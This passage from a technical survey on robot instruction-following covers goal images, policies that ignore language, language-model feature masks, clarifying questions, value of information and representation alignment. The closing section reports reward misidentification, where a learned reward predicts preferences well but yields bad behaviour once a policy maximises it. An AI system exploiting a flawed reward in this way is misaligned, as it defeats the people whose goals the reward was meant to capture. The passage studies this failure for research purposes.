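A simpler approach is to give a policy both the instruction and the goal image and train it to use them together. *GIFT* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds a goal image to existing vision-language-action models. It subtracts the features of the current view from those of the goal image and passes the difference to the model alongside the instruction. With one model, average success on simulated tasks rose from 74.5% to 80.5% in standard scenes and from 61.3% to 74.7% in scenes with altered backgrounds, lighting and distractors. But an image editor makes the goal image from the instruction and the first camera view, much as in π0.7, so the image contains nothing from the user beyond the instruction. The gains show that a goal image can help a policy act on an instruction.

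Liu and colleagues, who posed the problem of the closed locker, compared all the combinations. Their policy, FoAM, receives the instruction, the goal image and the current view. In training, it predicts the robot's next actions and also the visual features of the scenes those actions will lead to. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{foresight}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

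where the first term compares the predicted actions with an expert's, the second compares the predicted final scene with the goal image, and the third is a regulariser. The robot doesn't need the predicted scenes once training is over, so the policy then outputs only actions.

The table gives success rates in simulation, with 50 trials per task. The first three policies are versions of the same design without the foresight term.

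| Tasks | Instruction only (%) | Goal image only (%) | Both (%) | Both, with foresight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed (12) | 33 | 45 | 36 | 86 |
| Blocks (40) | 71 | 39 | 81 | 91 |
| Cabinet (14) | 50 | 52 | 55 | 75 |
| Locker (8) | 32 | 23 | 51 | 85 |
| Other (8) | 50 | 28 | 49 | 71 |
| New block colours (4) | 0 | 45 | 11 | 66 |

When different tasks have the same goal image, as with some of the blocks and the locker, the policy given both an image and an instruction did better than either policy given only one, even without foresight. With new colours, the policy given only a goal image could match the purple block in the image to the one on the table, but adding an instruction with an unfamiliar colour word cut success from 45% to 11%.

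The foresight term more than made up for this. It isn't obvious why, since the policy already receives the goal image and could satisfy the term by copying its input. Liu and colleagues think the term trains the policy to connect actions with their consequences. It may also just make the network keep the image's content in its internal representation, where the action predictor can use it.

Results on a real robot were less clear. FoAM put the melon on the right shelf in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 12 without the foresight term and 10 with the instruction alone. When the task was to insert a test tube into one of four holes, it succeeded in 11 of 40 trials, slightly fewer than the 13 without the foresight term.

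### Whether policies use the sentence

An instruction can determine which parts of a goal image matter only if the policy uses the instruction. Researchers have removed or changed the instruction and found that many current policies barely use it. Most of these experiments involve policies that receive an instruction and the current camera view, but no goal image.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model with every instruction hidden. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a popular collection of simulated tasks in four suites.

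| LIBERO suite | With instructions (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In the first three suites, each scene goes with one task, so a robot can identify the task from the scene. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, and a robot without an instruction can only guess which one to do. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, found the same pattern with a much smaller policy. Removing language cut its success rate on the Goal suite from 95.8% to 9.2%, but lowered it by at most 11.2 points on the other suites. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of two-armed tasks in which the scene always identifies the task, removing language raised the success rate by about 2.7 points.

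Lian and colleagues explain this with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The left side measures how much information the instruction $\ell$ and the action $a$ share, given the scene $v$. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction once the scene is known. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, this uncertainty is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. If every scene has only one task, it is zero, and the training data contain no evidence that the instruction affects the action.

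A goal image should make this worse. Adding a second picture cannot increase the uncertainty about the instruction, so $H(\ell \mid v, g) \le H(\ell \mid v)$. Even in the Goal suite, a picture of the finished task would usually reveal which of the ten tasks the robot had to do. A policy trained on relabelled goal images and matching instructions could therefore learn to ignore the instructions, except in cases like the locker. When a user later relies on the instruction to distinguish the fork from the cup, the policy will have had no practice using it that way.

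The remedy is training data that pair the same images with different instructions requiring different behaviour. Shen and colleagues built some of ConfigWM's data this way, pairing one cluttered image with nine queries and nine different clean images. Robot recordings rarely have this form because each shows one task.

Policies trained with instructions can also rely on the scene instead of the instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept familiar scenes unchanged and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. The table shows which object the robot went for.

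| Setting | Policy | Requested object (%) | Usual object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success at the usual task in these simulated scenes from 98.2% to 64.9%. So the text input can disrupt the policy, even though a sensible instruction seldom redirects it.

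Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the requested object could be identified from the networks' internal representations. A simple classifier could do this almost perfectly from the policy's representation of the instruction, and they conclude that the information is present but fails to control the action. The classifier's success is not very surprising, because it reads the part of the network that processes the instruction, which names the object. A more informative finding is that, after fine-tuning on robot data, these representations vary more with the scene and less with the requested object. The researchers caution that none of this proves what causes the failure.

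The familiar object itself seems to attract the robot. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026; not the GIFT team) gave three policies new instructions in LIBERO scenes, and average success was 20%. Average success rose to 40% when they removed the object that the policies had learned to pick up in each scene.

They also propose a correction that works without retraining the policy. It computes one action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and exaggerates the difference:

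$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Setting $\omega$ above 1 makes the instruction influence the policy's actions more than it normally would. With a separately trained vision-only model supplying $a_{\text{uncond}}$, this raised π0.5's success rate on the full set of new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%. The robot still completed the old task in 36.2% of trials.

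Lian and colleagues instead change the training, rewarding internal action representations that help predict the instruction better than the scene alone does. On a benchmark whose simulated scenes look different from the training data, the success rate rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Their own inequality implies, however, that such a reward can have little effect if the instruction can always be predicted from the scene.

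Instructions do control behaviour in some settings. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a test in which instructions were swapped over 21,350 simulated episodes. The policy followed the instruction in the suite where it was the only clue to the task, and ignored it where the layout predicted the task. In *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark built from scenes that can't be solved without the text, a policy could use a new description to find the right object, but it often grasped something even when the instruction had no valid target. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports that early versions of its model continued an action after the instruction had changed. The final model followed a request to put an object somewhere unusual, against the habits one would expect from its training data. Policies therefore don't have to rely on the scene, but one that succeeds on a standard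 benchmark may still be doing so.

### When the picture and the sentence disagree

An instruction that only selects which features of the goal image matter can't contradict the image. For example, "match the gap between the fork and the plate" is compatible with any image that shows both. The two can conflict when the instruction also gives a value for a feature, such as "put the fork to the left of the plate" when the image shows the fork on the right.

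There is little direct evidence about what robots do in such cases. The closest comes from Shen and colleagues, who kept ConfigWM's goal image but replaced the query with one for a different object in the scene. Averaged over the three tasks and all levels of distraction, success at the original task fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, barely above the 29.1% for random actions. The query necessarily overrides the image in this design, because it determines what the embeddings contain before the planner compares them. However, the robot didn't do anything else useful, because the wrong query named a distractor that it couldn't move, so its actions couldn't control the distance that the planner was supposed to reduce.

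When a goal image and an instruction conflict, the behavior of a policy that receives both depends on its training data. The experiments with changed instructions suggest that the policy would often follow what the robot sees, but in those experiments the instruction conflicted with a familiar scene, and a goal image might have more or less influence. Generated goal images can conflict with the instruction in practice. Liu and colleagues asked their image generator to show a test tube in the second hole, and it sometimes drew the tube in the first or third. They did not measure which hole the robot then chose.

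A robot can also create a conflict by misreading the instruction. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tests the language models inside several robot policies on ten placement goals, each worded in two ways. One small model interpreted all ten correctly when the instruction named the object to be moved before the reference object, but only four when the reference object came first, as in "to the right of the plate, put the fork". In one case, it interpreted a request to put a mustard bottle to the right of a box as meaning the left. A user who named the reference object first could therefore supply a correct photograph and a correct sentence that the robot would treat as conflicting.

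Left and right also depend on the viewpoint. If the user photographs the table from the side opposite the diner, a fork to the diner's right of the plate appears to the left of the plate in the picture. The larger model in the same tests interpreted all ten goals correctly in either wording from text alone. When it also had camera images and a description of each camera's position, its accuracy on the wording that began with the reference object fell to 89.9%.

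## Using language models and questions to select relevant features

GRIF and ConfigWM turn an instruction into numbers inside a network, so a user can't check which features of a goal image the robot will treat as relevant. A language model could instead produce a written list, which is easier to check. Given the user's request and the five features of the dining table, it would label each feature as relevant or irrelevant, selecting one of the 32 possible sets of relevant features. If the list included the lamp, the user could cross it out before the robot moved.

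### Language-Guided Abstraction

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, introduced an early method of this kind, called LGA. It has three steps:

1. Turn the camera image into text that lists the objects in view and their properties.
2. Have a language model (GPT-4) select the items that matter for the user's request.
3. Produce a new image that marks the relevant objects and blanks out everything else.

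A policy then learns from demonstrations, with these filtered images as its input. It never receives the request itself.

The tests used a simulated tabletop with 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. The program queried GPT-4 about each type, colour and texture separately, for example whether the target object could be a bowl or striped. For "something to drink water out of", the correct list was a bowl, a pan or a container, in any colour.

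Eighteen people also made lists of relevant features, writing some from scratch and correcting others that GPT-4 had filled in. Correcting a list took much less time than writing one. Across 13 tasks, policies trained with GPT-4's lists did about as well as those trained with people's lists and better than those trained on unfiltered images.

However, three of the researchers chose the correct lists in advance. A participant who wouldn't drink from a pan would have been marked down for leaving it off the list. The comparison therefore measures agreement with the researchers' idea of each task, not with what a particular user wanted. The simulator also supplied perfect outlines and names for the objects, whereas on a real robot most failures came from captioning errors.

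Peng and colleagues say that relative position may be hard to capture this way. A list containing the fork and the plate would therefore not narrow down the possible goals any further than tapping the two objects does.

### Masked IRL

LGA deletes whatever the language model labels irrelevant, so one wrong label can hide something the robot needs. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses the list more cautiously. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from demonstrations.

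A robot arm has to hand over a mug of coffee near a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers: the gripper's position (3) and orientation (9), the positions of the person (3) and the laptop (3), and the height of the table (1). For each demonstration and instruction, GPT-4o produces a mask $m$ with a 1 for each relevant number and a 0 for each irrelevant one. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the gripper and the laptop, six numbers in all.

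Training adds a penalty, the masking loss, to the usual loss for fitting the demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j=1}^{19} (1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|.$$

Here $r(s \mid \ell)$ is the reward for state $s$ under instruction $\ell$, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with random noise between 0 and 1 added to number $j$. If the reward changes when an irrelevant number changes, the loss goes up.

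A simple case shows why this is gentler than deletion. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, $r = \sum_j \theta_j s_j$. Noise $\varepsilon$ on number $j$ changes the reward by $\theta_j \varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ averages one half, so each state adds

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j:\,m_j = 0} |\theta_j|$$

to the loss. The penalty pulls the weights of masked features towards zero but doesn't fix them there. If the mask wrongly leaves out the laptop, and the demonstrations keep swerving around it, the laptop can still end up with a substantial weight. (The actual reward is a neural network, so this is only an approximation.)

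Hwang and colleagues simulated people who cared about up to five features, such as the mug's tilt and its distance from the laptop. Each feature could have a positive, negative or zero weight, which gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ possible preferences. They trained a single reward model on 40 of these and fine-tuned it on 30 others. They mainly measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two trajectories.

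Masked IRL was compared with a method that sets masked numbers to zero and with one that uses the instruction only as an extra input. The instruction-only method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well as Masked IRL. Setting numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Masked IRL tolerated the errors in GPT-4o's masks much better.

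The 1,200 demonstrations collected on a real robot arm covered 50 preferences. Regret was measured as the gap in true reward between the trajectory the robot chose and the best one available. Average regret was 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's masks than when the instruction was used only as an input, and 59.4% lower with perfect masks.

### Clarifying a vague instruction

People also give instructions like "Stay away" without saying from what. GPT-5 clarifies these instructions using the demonstration and the shortest path between the same start and end points. If the demonstration bends away from the table but the shortest path doesn't, the user probably meant "Stay away from the table".

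The test used six simple preferences, with instructions that left out either the object or the relation, such as "Table". GPT-5's suggestions included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time. The next table shows how clarification affected the masks. Precision is the share of kept features that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant features that the mask kept.

| Instruction | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
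|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53 | 91 |
| Vague, then clarified | 71 | 88 |
| Clear from the start | 79 | 100 |

Clarification mainly removed irrelevant features from the masks, but even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the features kept were irrelevant. On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than the instruction-as-input method with vague ones. This figure slightly overstates the gain, because Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate run.

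Masked IRL learns from demonstrations and does not include tests with goal images. Its mask and penalty should carry over to them fairly easily. If a robot learns a distance between a scene and a goal image, training could apply a similar penalty whenever moving the cup changes that distance. This would require either named features to perturb or an image editor that can move the cup in a picture.

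A photograph has no exact counterpart to the shortest path, but the closest substitute is probably a picture of the table before the user laid the fork. Given both pictures and the instruction "Put it there", a language model might work out that "it" is the fork.

What the demonstrations contribute is harder to replace. The mask for the laptop keeps two positions, and the robot learns from the demonstrations that the distance between them is what matters. A mask for the fork would also keep two positions, the fork's and the plate's, but a single photograph can't show that the distance between them is what matters.

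### Preferences that most people don't share

A language model's list of relevant features reflects what people usually care about. A model asked which features matter when laying a table would probably include the fork and leave out the cup. That list would be wrong for the user who wants the cup at the far edge and doesn't care about the fork.

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by looking for behaviour that the instruction doesn't explain. Suppose someone demonstrates "throw away the can" twice, once walking straight over a shirt on the floor and once going around a drill. The method gives GPT-4 both scenes and tells it that the behaviour changed. GPT-4 suggests hidden preferences, such as avoiding electronics, and assigns each a probability. The method then adds the most likely preference to its request for a list of relevant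 features. A real robot trained this way also avoided a laptop, which was not in the demonstrations.

The method did better than LGA on most of the nine simulated tasks, but the difference was statistically significant on only four. These tasks don't really test the objection, because their hidden preferences were common ones, such as keeping away from a hot stove.

The method learns personal preferences by asking the user. It asks when the entropy of the probabilities GPT-4 assigns to possible explanations, a measure of how evenly they are spread, exceeds 1. An even split between four explanations is above this threshold, but a 90–10 split between two is below it. The entropy was higher for tasks that depend on personal preferences, such as picking up someone's favourite food. In a study with 12 people, policies that used their answers did better than policies that used GPT-4's best guess.

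The participants also tried editing LGA's list of features directly, which they found more mentally demanding and much more frustrating than describing their preference in a sentence. So although a list that people can correct is useful, it may be better to let them correct it in their own words.

The threshold identifies cases in which GPT-4 is unsure, but not cases in which it is confident and wrong. For example, GPT-4 might be almost certain that the cup's position is irrelevant, and a user who cares about it would never be asked. The method also needs two demonstrations that differ informatively, and a single goal image provides nothing to compare.

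### Asking whether a detail matters

Another way to choose a question is to start from the robot's mistakes. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, consider a robot that has practised with ceramic mugs and crashes when asked to fetch a glass one. Their method has four steps:

1. The user demonstrates the task once.
2. The program edits the scene, changing as few visual details as possible, until the robot's existing policy acts much as the user did. Here, it changes the glass mug to a ceramic one.
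3. The user compares the failed attempt with the successful one in the edited scene, and answers whether the mug's material should matter.
4. If it shouldn't, the program copies the demonstration with many different materials and trains the policy on the copies.

The edited scene is a counterfactual, a version of events in which one thing was different. It shows which detail the policy depends on, but only the user can say whether the policy should depend on it. If the robot failed at the dining table because the cloth was missing, adding the cloth to the picture would reveal this. If the user then said the cloth shouldn't matter, that would rule out 16 of the 32 choices.

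People need this help because they can rarely tell from a failure what caused it. In a pilot study, none of the five participants could identify the relevant details better than chance from the robot's behaviour alone. In the main study, 20 people gave 240 answers across three simulated settings, and they identified the changed detail significantly more often with counterfactuals than without.

When the changed detail mattered to the task, participants correctly said so 79% of the time. The researchers had assigned the preferences, for instance by specifying a *blue* object, so the figure measures how well people apply a stated preference to a question. The method also needs a list of details to edit and searches it exhaustively, which would be slow in a cluttered kitchen.

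Merker and colleagues' robot names the feature it is unsure about. The candidates are features that vary more in the demonstrations than one would expect if the person had been controlling them. GPT-5.2 first removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about, so the robot can again fail to ask about unusual preferences. In a study with 12 people, new demonstrations improved the learned reward slightly when the robot had named the feature, by about 2% of the range of possible rewards, and made it slightly worse when the robot gave no explanation.

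Their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with a simpler task for the user. The robot shows two trajectories and asks which is better. It keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero, and makes no initial assumption about the weights of uncertain ones. It then picks the pair for which the user's answer should be most informative, which tends to be a pair that differs in an uncertain feature. For a fork laid at many angles, the robot could show one trajectory that leaves it straight and one that leaves it crooked.

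In simulation, this increased the reward of the robot's preferred trajectories by an average of 13.0% after five questions, compared with standard preference learning. The largest gain was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, naming the uncertain feature improved the results further and made the questions easier to answer. The robot started with the correct list of uncertain features, so the study didn't test what happens when the list is wrong.

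In simulations with a single uncertain feature, the benefit of naming that feature peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers showed how the person felt about it, but not how to balance it against the others.

### Asking which object the user means

*Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, AmbResVLM, to resolve ambiguous instructions. If someone says "put the cup on the tray" and there are two cups, the model generates a question about which one is meant. It then marks the chosen cup in the camera image for a separate robot policy. AmbResVLM has seven billion parameters and was fine-tuned on a few hundred pairs of images and instructions.

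In tests with a real robot, average success rose from 69.6% to 97.1%. The comparison method found objects by matching visual features from the demonstrations. The averages cover three tasks, with 20 trials per task in each row of the table.

| Scene | Matching visual features (%) | AmbResVLM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct objects | 97 | 98 |
| Added objects of the same colour | 95 | 98 |
| Added objects of the same kind | 77 | 95 |
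| User wants a different object from the demonstrations | 10 | 97 |

Nearly four fifths of the gain comes from the last row. There, a robot that had learned with a blue cup kept choosing the blue cup, and the comparison method gave the user no way to request the yellow one. The result shows how useful a user's answer can be, but gives little evidence about whether the robot asked at the right times.

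A separate test of when to ask was less encouraging. Half of the instructions were ambiguous, so always asking would have given 50% precision and 100% recall. AmbResVLM was hardly better than that in simulated scenes, with 52% precision and 97% recall, and worse in real scenes, with 48% precision and 78% recall.

Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, give the language model a scene graph to check before it asks a question. The graph lists objects, their properties and relations such as "on top of". The language model can look up parts of it to find out whether an instruction fits several objects or none. In simulation, the method detected ambiguity at least 4% better than earlier methods. A relation like "to the right of the plate" fits into such a graph, but "10 cm" would also need a measurement.

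### When a question is worth its cost

A robot that always asks is tiring to use. Five yes-or-no questions would be enough to pick one of the 32 choices for the dining table, but twenty features would take twenty questions, and most of the answers wouldn't change what the robot does.

A question is worth asking when the remaining possibilities call for different actions and the wrong action would cost more than the interruption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea, the value of information, to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. If $U(a)$ is how good action $a$ turns out to be for the user, and $y$ is the user's answer, the value of a question is

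$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

The value of a question is the expected result of acting after the answer minus the expected result of acting now. The robot should ask when this value outweighs the burden of asking.

Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the cup has to be at the far edge, as in the photograph. The user loses 10 points if the robot leaves the cup in the middle when its position matters, and 2 points if the robot moves the cup when its position doesn't matter, because the cup is full of tea that might spill. The user loses no points in the other two cases.

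| Probability that the cup's place matters | Best action without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Leave it | 0.1 |
| 10% | Leave it | 1.0 |
| 17% | Either | 1.7 |
| 50% | Move it | 1.0 |
| 90% | Move it | 0.2 |

The robot is most uncertain at a probability of 50%, but the question is most valuable at about 17%, where the two actions are equally good. A robot that used an entropy threshold to decide when to ask would therefore ask at the wrong time. If the cup already stood at the far edge, the question would be useless at any probability, because the robot would leave the cup there whatever the answer. Asking about the tablecloth is also useless if the robot can't fetch it from the wash.

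These values assume that people always answer correctly. If people were right 79% of the time, whether or not the detail mattered, the value at a probability of 10% would fall from 1.0 to about 0.4.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to language agents in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. Without any tuning, the calculation matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same comparison. It estimates the value of asking and the value of acting by generating several questions and actions and taking the best of each.

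The estimates depend on how well the agent predicts the consequences of its actions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) makes this testable by turning each decision into an optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate how much worse the agent's plan could be if a hidden fact stays unknown. The test includes control cases in which the fact makes no difference to the plan, so that an agent gets no credit for asking about everything. A similar test for goal images could pair a table where the cup is already at the far edge with one where it isn't.

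## When the robot cannot represent what the person cares about

A robot can only ask whether the cup's position matters if that position is on its list of features. Language-generated masks and counterfactual questions are also limited to the features on such a list, and the count of 32 choices for the dining table assumed one too. The targeted questions of Merker and colleagues find features that a demonstrator neglected, but they also require a feature map supplied in advance.

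Suppose the list includes the positions of the fork and the plate on the table, but not the gap between them. The user could answer every question about the list truthfully, and the robot still couldn't represent the goal.

### Human features and robot features

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) states the problem formally. A person and a robot observe the same scene differently, as $o_H$ and $o_R$. The person reduces $o_H$ to features $\phi_H(o_H)$, and the robot reduces $o_R$ to features $\phi_R(o_R)$. The person judges the scene with a reward that depends on $\phi_H$. The robot tries to learn that reward from the person's demonstrations, corrections or examples, but the reward it learns can depend only on $\phi_R$.

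Suppose a robot's only feature is the fork's position. On two tables the fork is at 30 cm, but the plate is at 20 cm on one and 25 cm on the other, so the gaps between fork and plate are 10 cm and 5 cm. The feature has the same value for both tables, so any reward function built on it gives them the same score, however many photographs the robot is given.

*Representation alignment* is the agreement between the two sets of features. Bobu and colleagues measure it as

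$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_s \big\lVert F^\top \phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \big\rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R).$$

The matrix $F$ estimates each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's features. The first term is the total error over all scenes $s$ with the best possible weights. The second term adds $\lambda$ for each of the robot's features, since irrelevant features give the robot more chances to learn a coincidence. For the two tables, with the gap as the person's only feature, the measure works out as follows.

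| Robot's features | Best estimate of the gap | Squared error | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork position | 0.25 × fork position | 12.5 | $\lambda$ |
| Fork and plate positions | Fork position − plate position | 0 | $2\lambda$ |
| Gap | Gap | 0 | $\lambda$ |

Raw camera images also contain the gap, and a complicated enough function could extract it. But the robot would need a great many examples from the person to learn that function, so the measure allows only weighted sums.

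This measure can't be computed in practice, because nobody can write down $\phi_H$ for a real person and the sum covers every possible scene. The penalty is also crude, because including the lamp's brightness adds $\lambda$ whether or not brightness correlates with anything in the training data. Bobu and colleagues mainly use the measure to compare kinds of representation across more than 100 papers. Hand-written feature lists are easy to read but incomplete, while embeddings trained without human supervision are compact but may contain the wrong information. They conclude that better alignment always requires human effort, whether in collecting data, writing features or designing training tasks.

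### Low confidence as a sign of a missing feature

A robot can sometimes detect from a person's choices that its features are inadequate. A common model of human choice says that people pick better options more often, but not always:

$$P(\text{option}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\theta^\top \phi(\text{option})\big).$$

The weights $\theta$ describe what the person prefers, and $\beta \ge 0$ describes how closely their choices follow those preferences. At $\beta = 0$ the person is equally likely to choose any option, and at a very large $\beta$ they nearly always choose the best one.

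Most earlier methods set $\beta$ in advance. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) estimates $\beta$ together with $\theta$ and treats $\beta$ as a measure of confidence. It fixes the length of $\theta$ at 1, because doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ would give the same probabilities. If $\beta$ is low for every possible $\theta$, no weighting of the known features explains what the person did.

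Suppose the fork can go 0, 10 or 20 cm from the plate, and the robot's only feature is the gap in units of 10 cm. The three options have feature values 0, 1 and 2, and the user always takes the middle one. Its probability under the model is

$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\beta\theta}}{1 + e^{\beta\theta} + e^{2\beta\theta}} = \frac{1}{e^{-\beta\theta} + 1 + e^{\beta\theta}}.$$

The two exponentials in the last denominator add up to at least 2, so the probability is never more than 1/3. It reaches 1/3 only when $\beta = 0$. A positive $\theta$ favours the widest gap and a negative $\theta$ favours no gap, so either one makes the middle option less likely. With $\theta = 1$ or $-1$, its probability falls to 24% at $\beta = 1$ and 12% at $\beta = 2$. The best fit is therefore no preference, even though the user is almost perfectly predictable.

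A second feature, the distance from the correct gap, would be 1, 0 and 1 for the three options. If the user dislikes this distance and $\beta$ is 5, the middle option has a probability of about 99%. The probability of ten middle choices in a row is then 87%, compared with 1 in 59,049 under the best fit without the new feature. The robot could already measure the gap, but it lacked a feature for the gap's distance from the correct one, and no weight on the gap alone can replace that feature.

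Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency of motion, distance to the table and distance to a laptop, all computed from known positions rather than images. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low for all weights.

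Corrections need a faster calculation, because the robot is already moving when somebody pushes it. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u_H \rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^* \rVert^2\big)},$$

where $u_H$ is the person's push and $u_H^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. The constant $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and this $\lambda$ measures how much the person dislikes effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, and sideways motion doesn't affect it. If someone pushes with 3 units of force downwards and 4 sideways, the difference in the brackets is $25 - 9 = 16$. With 3 units down and only 1 sideways, it is $10 - 9 = 1$, so the confidence is 16 times as high. A large sideways push suggests that the person was trying to change something other than height.

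In a second study, another 12 people corrected the robot in four tasks. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, learning less from low-confidence corrections brought its behaviour significantly closer to the ideal than learning from every correction at full strength. The two approaches did about equally well when the robot had the feature. Without the feature, the robot still didn't learn what people wanted and only avoided learning something else instead. It could also use low confidence as a cue to stop and ask.

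This kind of detection needs several choices, and a single goal image is only one, so a set of goal images could work better. If the fork and plate both change position across the photographs and the robot has no feature for the gap between them, the best-fitting explanation will again be that the user has no preference. People seldom take ten photographs of a table they don't care about, and a robot designed to account for this could treat that result as a warning that it may lack a feature.

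### Noise and badly learned features

Low confidence can also come from clumsy demonstrations. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the mathematically best path drops it straight to the table and then moves it along just above the surface. A single demonstration therefore gave an unclear result even though the robot had the right feature, while all 12 demonstrations together identified it.

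More data helps because careless errors vary from one attempt to the next, while the effect of a missing feature repeats. Someone who chose at random among the three fork positions would pick the same one ten times in a row only about once in 20,000 attempts. But $\beta$ alone can't distinguish random choices from those of a user who always takes the middle, since the best fit is zero in both cases. The robot also has to check whether the choices it can't explain follow a pattern. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, point out that a robot often can't wait for more data because it has to respond to a correction immediately.

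They also distinguish a missing feature from one the robot has learned badly. A robot might have learned to avoid a laptop that always stood in one place. When the laptop moves, the person's corrections no longer fit the feature, and a robot that assumes a feature is missing will learn a second laptop feature for the new place. Each move would add another feature and increase the number of coincidences the robot could learn.

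Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test for this. After a correction with low confidence, the robot goes through four steps:

1. It calculates how far each object has moved since training.
2. It shifts both its planned path and the corrected path back to where the object used to be.
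3. It recalculates its confidence there, one feature at a time.
4. If a feature now explains the correction, the robot attaches that feature to the object and moves it to the object's new place. If none does, the robot asks the person to teach a new one.

In one simulation, a person pushed the robot's arm away from a laptop that had moved. At the laptop's new position, the robot's laptop and vase features were both zero with or without the push, so neither could explain it. After the features were shifted, the push lowered the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6 and left the vase feature at zero. The robot could therefore conclude that its laptop feature was only in the wrong place. A robot that learned where to put the fork when the plate was at the left end of the table could run the same test after the plate moved to the right.

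Lourenço and colleagues demonstrate the method only with one simulated arm and two objects, and they don't report how often its diagnosis is right. The method assumes that each push concerns a single feature. They also leave open how to recognise when a feature is wrong because the robot had too little training data, or when a person's choices don't follow the exponential model.

### When a wrong feature fits

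The robot's confidence does not reveal the error if a wrong feature happens to explain what the person did. For example, Bobu and colleagues again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but had them start from a different position. Some of the resulting paths also stayed far from the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

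Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this failure systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They use *reward misidentification* for a learned reward that accurately predicts people's preferences on new test data but produces bad behaviour when a robot maximises it. Each of their three simulated tasks had a predefined true reward, which they used to label the better trajectory in 52,326 pairs. They trained a reward network on these labels, then trained a policy on the network's output. The network's input was a list of quantities, such as positions and speeds, that included everything the true reward depended on.

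| Task | Accuracy on new pairs (%) | Success with learned reward (%) | Success with true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feed a person | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

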